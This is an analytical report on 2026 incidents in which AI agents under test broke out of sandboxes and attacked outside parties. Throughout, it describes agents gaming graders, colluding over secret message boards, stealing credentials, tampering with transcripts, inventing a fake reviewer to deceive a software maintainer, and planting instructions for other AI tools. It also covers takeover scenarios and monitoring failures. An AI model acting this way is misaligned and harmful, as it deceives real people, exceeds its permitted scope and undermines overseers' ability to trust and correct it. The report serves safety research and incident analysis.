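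The three investigators could not have read all this material in six days, because a single transcript was often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked what they could. The AI made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it was often biased in favour of the agent it was reading about. For example, the agent that proposed a change to Hugging Face's software had given it a harmless-sounding description, and the AI's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI review the case, it suggested that the first AI might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

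GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm this.

These problems affect some findings much more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents is reliable because it comes from a simple text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI's classification, though the attack left plenty of evidence elsewhere. Claims about why agents joined, or whether they meant to deceive anyone, depend heavily on how the AI interpreted the agents' reasoning. The AI tended to be too charitable, so the finding that agents rarely tried to fool people deserves the most caution.

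### Experiments on secret channels

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of the channel itself, which the incident can't. *Colosseum* (2026) did this on a small scale by giving groups of AI agents joint problems in settings that resemble work in hospitals, software development and logistics. In one version, two of the agents also had a secret channel, but nobody told them to collude. A control group had no such channel.

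The researchers measured collusion by calculating how much the pair's actions favoured the pair, and by having a language model rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, averaging its scores over three differently worded sets of instructions. Introducing the secret channel changed both measures. Both are useful because two agents might plan to collude and then not do it, or favour each other without discussing it. The result suggests that an opportunity to talk privately can be enough to change how agents behave towards the rest of a team, though it is little evidence of whether they would commit a crime together.

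*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests twelve models in two games to see whether they will knowingly accept an unfair advantage. In Liar's Bar, players compete by deceiving each other. In Cleanup, they compete for resources but have to cooperate to maintain the environment that provides them. The researchers offered agents a secret channel or a secret hint, told them plainly that it was unfair to the other players, and let them decline. They worded the offer six ways to see how much the wording affected the choice.

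OpenAI's agents never faced such a clear choice. They found a board full of useful messages and often began contributing to it soon afterwards. The same paper cites earlier experiments closer to their situation, in which an attacker induced agents to collude by making it look as if the others had already agreed. An agent that reached the board on 11 July saw much the same thing, but in this case the other agents really had agreed.

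## Why the OpenAI agents did it, and what that says about the danger

OpenAI names four patterns of misbehaviour that led to the break-in: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. To find out where these patterns came from, OpenAI examined the written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and test runs. The METR and Redwood Research investigation did not cover training, so it can't be used to check this part of OpenAI's account.

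### What training rewarded

OpenAI says the agents' attempts to look up answers online were a primary driver of the incident. It also found that models involved in the incident had cheated in more elaborate ways during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent used a security hole in this set-up to get the original, then copied that into its answer. In its reasoning, it wondered whether there was a "grading integrity issue", then decided that it just needed to solve the task. It received a high reward, which made the behaviour more likely in future.

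Another case began with a faulty task. An agent had to publish a post with a particular last-updated time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had far more permissions than it needed. It used them to take full control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but its training runs are so large that broken tools and small mistakes in the set-up still get through.

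OpenAI then measured how often agents probed parts of their environment that they had no legitimate reason to examine. Typically, the agents searched for hidden files or grading code, inspected network settings, or tested the limits of their tools. The rate of probing rose over a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

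The rise is fairly believable, since monitors improved with hindsight would find more cases overall but shouldn't by themselves create an upward trend. The cause is less certain. A model gets more skilful during training, and a more skilful agent would find more openings even if nobody had rewarded it for looking. To separate the effect of skill from that of reward, OpenAI would have to repeat the training with the loopholes closed, and it doesn't report having done so. In both examples, though, the reward came directly from the unauthorised act, which the published evidence doesn't show for ROME's cryptocurrency mining.

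Most of the cheating was much simpler, such as finding answers on public websites or in the version history of code. In ordinary work, users often want this. A programmer who asks for a fix would be pleased if someone had already written one. So OpenAI can't just penalise every shortcut, and some of the habits it rewards for good reasons are similar to the ones that caused trouble.

### Tasks that no model had solved

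ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22 percent. These tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task may be very hard rather than impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended security hole. OpenAI's models had failed to solve a smaller share than that, possibly because OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct answer however the agent got it.

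The 93 percent is also partly due to how long the agents ran. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so one that is stuck has longer to find the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer, and it gave some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy. The published figures don't show how much of the effect came from the difficulty of the tasks and how much from the extra time.

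OpenAI trains its agents to persist because long tasks require it, and they rarely gave up. An agent given an impossible task eventually runs out of legitimate approaches. It can then either report failure, which probably earned little or no reward in training, or try illegitimate approaches. OpenAI has since started rewarding agents that recognise a broken task and stop.

### From notes to a shared goal

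OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams. A model can start a few helper agents, divide up the work and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that the research model generalised from this training. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found another way to communicate, usually by accident at first. One agent would leave a note in a shared service, perhaps as a reminder to itself. Another would find the note, realise that other agents were present and start using the same service. OpenAI describes messages in which an agent gives its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another.

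The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Reward may explain this, since a shared answer can raise an agent's score, unlike a stray note. But message boards were also filling up in May and June, while OpenAI was training these models, so a later agent would have found more there worth taking.

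The evidence that agents adopted one another's goals is weaker, because OpenAI gives examples but no measured rate. One example is the agent that accepted "GO" as permission. Another agent wrote that its task had been a hacking exercise but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI says some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

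The outside investigators used AI tools to analyze the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and the results were similar. The tools labeled 66 agents as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. The main motive still seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for roughly 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, many agents wanted access because it was generally useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but nearly all of them wanted it to pass a test.

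### A check that didn't exist

Most agents already had the correct answer to their task and could have submitted it for full marks. They carried on because they believed, wrongly but reasonably, that their method would be checked too. The public version of ExploitGym requires both the right answer and the use of the intended security hole, and the agents' instructions warned that any other approach would fail. Some agents were still working on the attack days after they had found their answer. OpenAI concludes that they did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

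OpenAI calls this metagaming, which means reasoning explicitly about how training or testing works to get more reward. It complicates the usual remedy for reward hacking, which is to repair the flaw in the grader. The agents were trying to beat a grader they imagined, based on a paper, some public code and their instructions. Repairing the real grader would have made no difference unless the agents had learned of the repairs.

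The mistake also made the agents easier to catch. If they had known how OpenAI scored them, many would probably have submitted their answers and stopped. That might have spared Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have recorded successes on tasks its models hadn't solved and might have taken much longer to learn that its agents were cooperating.

Concern about the score also sometimes held agents back. One agent had prepared a way to interfere with its own scoring, but dropped the plan after estimating that its existing answer was over 90 percent likely to pass anyway. It also estimated that interfering would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might ruin the run in more than 20 percent. The calculation was sensible, but it shouldn't reassure supervisors much, because the agent might have gone ahead if the odds had been different.

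### The dispute over what the incident means

OpenAI's two descriptions of the incident are in some tension. In its August blog post, OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and says it shows that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions a "byproduct" of trying to solve the test and attributes them to an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers coincided. An outlier can still be a warning, but the second description makes the incident sound like the result of an unlucky combination that OpenAI could avoid next time.

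Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this treats a deep problem as a routine one. He argues that any large collection of tasks will include some impossible ones, and that companies make their models persistent on purpose. The messages were more unusual, but they arose largely because persistent agents were stuck on impossible tasks, so the combination was much less of a coincidence than it looks. He approves of most of OpenAI's planned repairs, but objects that the company concentrates on closing loopholes when the real problem is a model that tries to cheat. He also argues that a plan for making AI safe has to work despite constant ordinary mistakes.

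OpenAI's evidence supports Mowshowitz on the mistakes. Nobody meant to give an agent a spreadsheet task that needed the internet, and the company says it can't guarantee that every training task is solvable. He also expects OpenAI's general approach to training to break down fairly soon, and prefers Anthropic's, which relies more on giving a model good character. One incident can't establish that he is right, and early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview also searched for credentials and hid forbidden edits, though on a much smaller scale.

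Ajeya Cotra, giving her own view rather than METR's, sees the incident as major evidence that AI could take over. It felt to her more than 50 percent of the way from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full takeover, though she is judging distance, not probability. Her judgement reflects how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how much they deceived.

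In Cotra's scenario, AI agents work toward takeover from inside the AI company. They first set up a rogue deployment, meaning they keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge, and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. They then bring newer, more capable models into the group. Meanwhile, the company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls how the company develops its next models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same AI systems. In late August, Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, but she was not predicting a takeover by then.

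Several elements of that first step were present in July. Agents had created administrator accounts for themselves, obtained credentials for OpenAI's security sensors and left behind material that later agents used to regain access. The missing element was an aim that lasted beyond the test. Cotra acknowledges that the agents did little to hide from people, though she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators. How close the agents came to a takeover therefore depends on how readily a more capable model would develop such an aim, which the incident doesn't show. Her worry seems reasonable to me, but the 50 percent figure is too loosely defined to test.

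Other writers see mainly a security failure. In July, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that no agent had gone rogue, because systems taking ExploitGym are designed to get around internet restrictions and hack into servers. He thought the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents did not need the caching service they escaped through. According to an essay in Lawfare, OpenAI's disclosure was the most revealing part of the affair because it described neither negligence nor a badly configured sandbox.

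Later reports support Newport's claim that OpenAI was sloppy. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials, left its reasoning monitors off and let the test continue after the June alert. The reports give much weaker support to his other point, because ExploitGym directs an agent to attack one program through one security hole, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Newport wrote a month before that reasoning became public.

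Better security would have given the agents fewer opportunities, but they would still have exploited the ones they found. Axios reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was warned before the incident that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Earlier tests had shown models escaping their environments and attempting real damage. If that is accurate, OpenAI was careless about a known problem with its models, and the security and alignment readings are both right.

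Much of the disagreement over the word "rogue" is about whether the agents rebelled. Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist, told Scientific American that the agents had not really run amok. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless they are explicitly trained not to. He adds that competition gives a company little reason to impose safety controls on its own. On this account, the agents did not rebel, but the fault still lies partly in the model. OpenAI's findings make that fault a little worse, because training had sometimes rewarded the forbidden means.

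### Were the test conditions to blame?

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) notes that the agents did this in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately turned off safety guardrails. If the behaviour depends on a hacking test and missing safeguards, we may learn little from it about the agents people actually use.

The best evidence for this objection comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran after the incident to measure how often a model taking ExploitGym compromised infrastructure outside its task. Some runs used the brief, generic instructions that OpenAI gives to research models under test. Others used its production set-up, which includes fuller standing instructions and the software that connects a customer's model to its tools. The production set-up could reduce the rate of these compromises more than 100-fold. OpenAI also tested auto-review, a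 safeguard in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

A drop that large is good evidence that whether these models break into things depends on the circumstances. OpenAI's standing instructions for its coding agent encourage the model to stay within bounds, and apparently it mostly does. But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so it isn't clear which helped. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested. The company had locked away the research model by late July, so it may well have used a different one.

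OpenAI also reports the 100-fold fall without the starting rate. If a model used to break out in half of its runs, it would now do so in one run in 200. If it used to break out in one run in 100, it would now do so in one in 10,000. Either rate could matter to a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and dividing that by 100 leaves seven. The actual number might have been zero, because so few agents might never have found one another. But a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to read the company's files.

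The objection's point about hacking tests is weaker. OpenAI's agents had already tried to break out of their sandbox during a spreadsheet task in May, and Mythos Preview searched for credentials during ordinary programming work. But a hacking test gives many skilled agents a reason to look for security holes, which explains much of the attack's size.

So the test conditions explain much of how often the agents misbehaved and how far they got, but the tendency to misbehave remains. The production result should reassure OpenAI's customers more than its staff, because a company's most capable models run first in training and testing, often without the customer safeguards, and that is where the message boards appeared.

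### What a break-in reveals about motive

An invented example shows how little a dangerous act may reveal about the motive behind it. Suppose that 1 percent of models seek power, in the sense that they would pursue it beyond any task, and that half of these would break into an outside company in a certain test. A model then breaks in. How much more its supervisors should suspect it depends on how often the other 99 percent of models would do the same. If 5 percent of them would, Bayes' rule gives

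P(seeks power | broke in) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

If 40 percent of them would, replacing 0.05 with 0.40 gives about 1.2 percent. The same sums are easier to follow as counts.

| Out of 10,000 invented models | If 5% of the others break in | If 40% of the others break in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power-seeking models that break in | 50 | 50 |
| Other models that break in | 495 | 3,960 |
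| Share of break-ins due to power-seeking models | about 9% | about 1.2% |

A break-in is stronger evidence that a model is seeking power if ordinary models rarely break in. In that case, power-seeking is about nine times as likely as it seemed before the break-in. If ordinary models often break in, the estimate hardly changes, because most models that break in are just trying to finish a task.

The Hugging Face attack looks closer to the 40 percent case. Training had rewarded similar acts, many of the tasks had no solution, and an agent on the board could see hundreds of others taking part. Under those conditions, a model that cared only about its score might well have joined in. The number of attackers is weaker evidence about motive than it seems, because all or nearly all of the 700 were copies of two models. It does show how reliably those two models behave this way in that situation.

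Some acts would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking, because a model with only a task to finish would have little reason to commit them. In the 40 percent case of the invented example, suppose that 10 of the 50 power-seeking models that broke in would also work to keep their access after their task was over, and that only 4 of the other 3,960 would. A model caught doing this would then have roughly a 70 percent chance (10/14) of being a power-seeker.

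In the July records, agents helped strangers with no benefit to themselves, and some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. A wish for a high score doesn't explain this alone. The agents might have shared a goal, but they might equally have learned teamwork in training and applied it in the wrong place. The evidence on deceiving people makes a long-term plan seem less likely, since Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about how to evade humans.

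### Why the motive can matter less than the access

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access, whatever its goal. The credentials for OpenAI's security sensors would have been equally useful to an agent trying to cheat on a test and to one trying to escape permanently. In his list, Karnofsky likewise judges acts by their effect. An agent with a harmless goal can also leave behind access that an agent with a worse goal could use.

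The agents' tampering with their own records is probably the clearest case. At least 20 percent of the agents the investigators examined showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but some of the transcripts it gave the investigators contained altered results. Those transcripts may be separate from the logs OpenAI was describing, and the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Even so, people were relying on the transcripts to work out what had happened, and the agents had altered some of them without any apparent wish to deceive a person.

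Motive still matters for deciding what to do next. An agent that cheats because its task is impossible may stop if it has an honest way to give up, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that clearer standing instructions may help a great deal. An agent that wanted power for its own purposes could follow the same instructions only while it expected to be watched.

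## Test agents that deceived outsiders: the UK and Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's agents rarely tried to fool people. But less than two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in ended, an agent in a British government test spent more than a day lying to people who had no connection with the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes what its agents did between 25 and 28 July.

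### The test and its counts

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. The agents' sandboxes kept them away from the institute's other systems, but UK AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

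In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. UK AISI found no such actions by the other five models, though they had only 44 runs between them. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Most of the actions were also part of one long effort by one agent.

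### A stranger's software project

This agent searched GitHub, a public site where developers share and discuss code, for a way into its target. It chose a small network-scanning program whose developer had nothing to do with the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the domain of the developer's email address appeared in a record of sites that machines in the test network had looked up, and the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's software would give it control of the target. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches its victims through software they already trust.

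Anyone can propose a change to a GitHub project, but its maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent invented a developer and proposed a change containing hidden malware. Reuters (2026) identified the person who noticed as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects after more than 20 internship rejections. He posted a public warning.

The agent replied that its code was harmless. It then invented a second person, supposedly an engineer in Germany, who claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning reproduced by Willison (2026), it planned to wait a few minutes so that the endorsement "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Writing as the first invented person, the agent then thanked the second for the independent check.

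The agent also changed its proposal to look harmless, and claimed that it had left the malicious part in by accident after private testing. It considered starting again under a new identity. Meanwhile, it emailed two developers under false names, sometimes with harmful files, and hid instructions for an AI coding assistant in another of the maintainer's projects.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He had assumed his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it. The chatbot helped to catch the agent, which was also a Claude model. The maintainer refused the change.

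### Shared accounts and other actions

Agents also set up malicious repositories and appealed when GitHub suspended one of their accounts. They planted instructions where they expected other people's AI tools to pick them up.

Some agents cooperated across separate runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published the login details of its own GitHub account so that others taking the test could use it, and later left them written instructions. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, one agent wrote rules for sharing GitHub's usage limits and asked the others to post any solutions they found. This unsanctioned coordination was on a much smaller scale than at OpenAI, but it was harder to control because it took place on a public website. OpenAI could wipe its own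 package service, whereas UK AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left.

### From deceiving a stranger to deceiving a supervisor

The maintainer and Demir did not supervise the agent, so lying to them was a less direct step toward disempowerment than lying to the institute's staff would have been. But companies that let agents write software often rely on a person to approve each change, which was also the maintainer's job. An agent willing to invent a colleague who vouches for its work could try the same thing on its own supervisor.

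The second identity was the most worrying part because it undermined the usual safeguard against human error, a second opinion. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves harmful code one time in ten. Two reviewers who judge independently will both approve it one time in a hundred. If the agent controls one of them, the chance goes back up to one in ten, and probably higher, since the real reviewer thinks someone else has already checked the code.

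Engineers can close a security hole once they know about it, as OpenAI did in July, but they can't fix misplaced trust in the same way. People who share software have to trust strangers to some extent to get any help, and an agent can keep arguing for longer than a volunteer wants to. In Irregular's experiments, an agent sometimes wore down an AI reviewer by persisting, and in this incident two accounts were enough to make a person doubt a correct judgement.

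Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had crossed from autonomous hacking into "interactive deception". UK AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. According to The Record, the institute also said that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incidents had involved deception directed at people. That is a slight overstatement, because one of OpenAI's agents had given a misleading description of its proposed change to Hugging Face's software. But no earlier published case involved an agent that kept up several false identities and adapted its story when a person challenged it.

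### What caught the agent, and what was missing

Human review kept the harmful code out of the project, and network monitoring led UK AISI staff to stop the tests. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security tools detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the GitHub proposal and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They later reviewed more than 212,000 messages from the tests.

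The quick response came after up to three days of unsanctioned activity. UK AISI did not monitor the agents' actions in real time, and neither network restrictions nor cyber classifiers limited what the agents could do online. The outcome also depended heavily on luck. Demir had no duty to inspect the project, and when a suspicious outsider tested the agent's code in an isolated environment, the agent briefly had access to that environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

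Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and The Record reports that at one point this model apparently refused to continue, writing that it wouldn't help with plans for social engineering (manipulating people to get access). UK AISI took the refusal as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. It is better evidence that the plan looked deceptive to another model than that Mythos 5 knew it was deceiving real people, but a person who had received the refusal as an alert would have had good reason to look.

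UK AISI acknowledges its own part in this. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed those instructions. In a number of runs it also gave agents the wrong prompt, which led them to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. The wrong prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs with the right one. The institute warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere.

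Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. Those conditions explain the malware better than they explain the invented engineer, though. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calls the experiment reasonable but says purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

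### Anthropic's accidental internet access

Anthropic had disclosed similar cases five days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its past cybersecurity tests on 23 July, after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. All took place in test environments run by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access.

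In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real but didn't stop.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry from which programmers install software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and some email services required a phone number. To buy a number, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials. It eventually found a free email service. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the agent used to get into a security company's database.

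In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

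| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Given on purpose | Left open by mistake; prompts said there was none |
| Scale | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Four incidents in seven runs, six of them found among 141,006 |
| Main method | Deceiving people | Breaking into systems |
| Detection | Network alert within about three days | Search of old transcripts, up to seven months later |
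| Coordination between agents | Yes | None found |
| Attempts to conceal | Yes | None found |

The two rates of misbehaviour are not comparable, because every agent in the UK test had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which it thought a model might have gained access. Most of those models may never have had any. The difference in detection is more informative. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI hadn't gone first. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

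### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that real systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now also blames the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning in favour of whatever lets the task continue.

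The evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from the run with the malicious package. Anthropic showed each of the agent's tool results, without the surrounding history, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the agent had clearly said this after only about 1 percent of its actions during the incident. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but rarely did so while it had a plan to finish.

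Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the agent was about to commit to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the agent said it was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the agent went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live reliably stopped it from using its original route. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because it carried on in most replays.

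Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of its task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, as it did here, the agent no longer has a rule to follow.

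The UK agent's beliefs are just as hard to establish. It wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", iTnews reports, but it appears to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much it would take to change the agent's mind. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary they write themselves, and in its summary this agent had called the people it was targeting "personas". The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the agent continue with simulated tools.

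With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. But when they interrupted the model and asked about the attack, it usually said after about four clarifications that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A supervisor who asked this model about its plans might therefore get a sensible answer and then see it act against that answer. These trials began in the middle of an attack, so they show how hard the agent was to stop but don't measure how readily it would start one.

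When it did insist that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were poor. In 90 percent of its answers it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also have such files. Sometimes it argued that the date, 2026, must be fake. The researchers catalogued 15 invalid arguments, all favouring the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found no single root cause, and the rate of biased reasoning didn't rise over the training runs it examined.

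An agent that has convinced itself of something false can also mislead its supervisors unintentionally. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These monitors would have missed the malicious package because the agent's arguments led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the UK attack was a freak event by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rate was 8 percent for Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 percent or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and zero for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 didn't try, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, such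 as being unable to open an account.

The figure for Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. The low rates for the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment and may have behaved well for that reason. Rates of harmful action were much higher in Anthropic's own re-creation of a hacking challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, at roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5 and 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models do better in both tests, but I wouldn't use either test to predict what they would do on the real internet.

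Both organisations have asked METR for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement, signed by early September, gives METR an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. UK AISI said in November that it was also sharing its transcripts. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the UK incident by early December. UK AISI has also been scanning about 40,000 older test runs for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

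## Penalising the behaviours or only watching for them

After an incident like the one in the UK test, a developer has transcripts of a model doing something it should never do. The developer can use them to train the model not to do it, or keep them to test whether training has worked. It is hard to use the same cases for both, because a model trained on a test will tend to pass it even if the underlying problem remains.

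### The case for penalties

In the 2022 post that lists these behaviours, Karnofsky also argues for penalising them. An AI in real use may get chances to take control that it never had in training. Developers can't collect examples of those future situations, but they can imitate them for adversarial training. This suits acts that are wrong in every task, because developers can aim for very high reliability without removing useful behaviour.

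Karnofsky hoped that such training would correct a model that had learned a slightly wrong goal, and teach it in detail which acts risk a penalty. The model might also encounter so many fake chances to gain reward by forbidden means that it treats any such chance as probably fake. It then couldn't be confident that a real chance to disempower people was genuine.

In his extreme example, the developer puts an AI in an environment where it can take complete control of its own reward signal for a substantial period, and trains it not to. A model that cares only about reward could hardly face a stronger temptation. The control would have to be partly fake, because the developer must still be able to penalise the AI for taking it.

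Karnofsky also suggested especially large penalties for misbehaviour that is hard to detect. Suppose a forbidden act earns g when supervisors miss it and costs L when they notice, which happens with probability p. On average the act earns

(1 − p)g − pL.

The average is negative only if L is greater than g(1 − p)/p. The penalty has to exceed the gain if supervisors notice half of all cases, and nine times the gain if they notice one in ten. The danger is that a model can lose less by becoming harder to catch as well as by giving up the act. Each percentage point off p raises the average by (g + L)/100, so a larger penalty strengthens both incentives.

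### A model that recognises tests

Karnofsky was very unsure how much adversarial training would help. He worried that a capable model would realise that it had been punished only in training and could get away with the same acts in real use. He would worry much less if developers could use what the researcher Paul Christiano calls relaxed adversarial training, which means simulating a situation for the model that nobody can produce. His example was a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2022. Developers who could do this could train a model on situations very like a real chance of takeover.

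In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research ran the best-known test of ordinary training. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught the models a short set of written principles against deception and trained them to reason about these before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

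That is roughly a thirtyfold fall, but some serious misbehaviour remained. The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. So an unknown share of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests.

Later work has concentrated on that gap. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) treats whether training against misaligned preferences will fail as a central question. In July, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with OpenAI, proposed a way to measure how far a model is pursuing reward. It gives the example of a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. A model that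 behaves well in every test may similarly have learned something close to good behaviour that differs from it in other situations.

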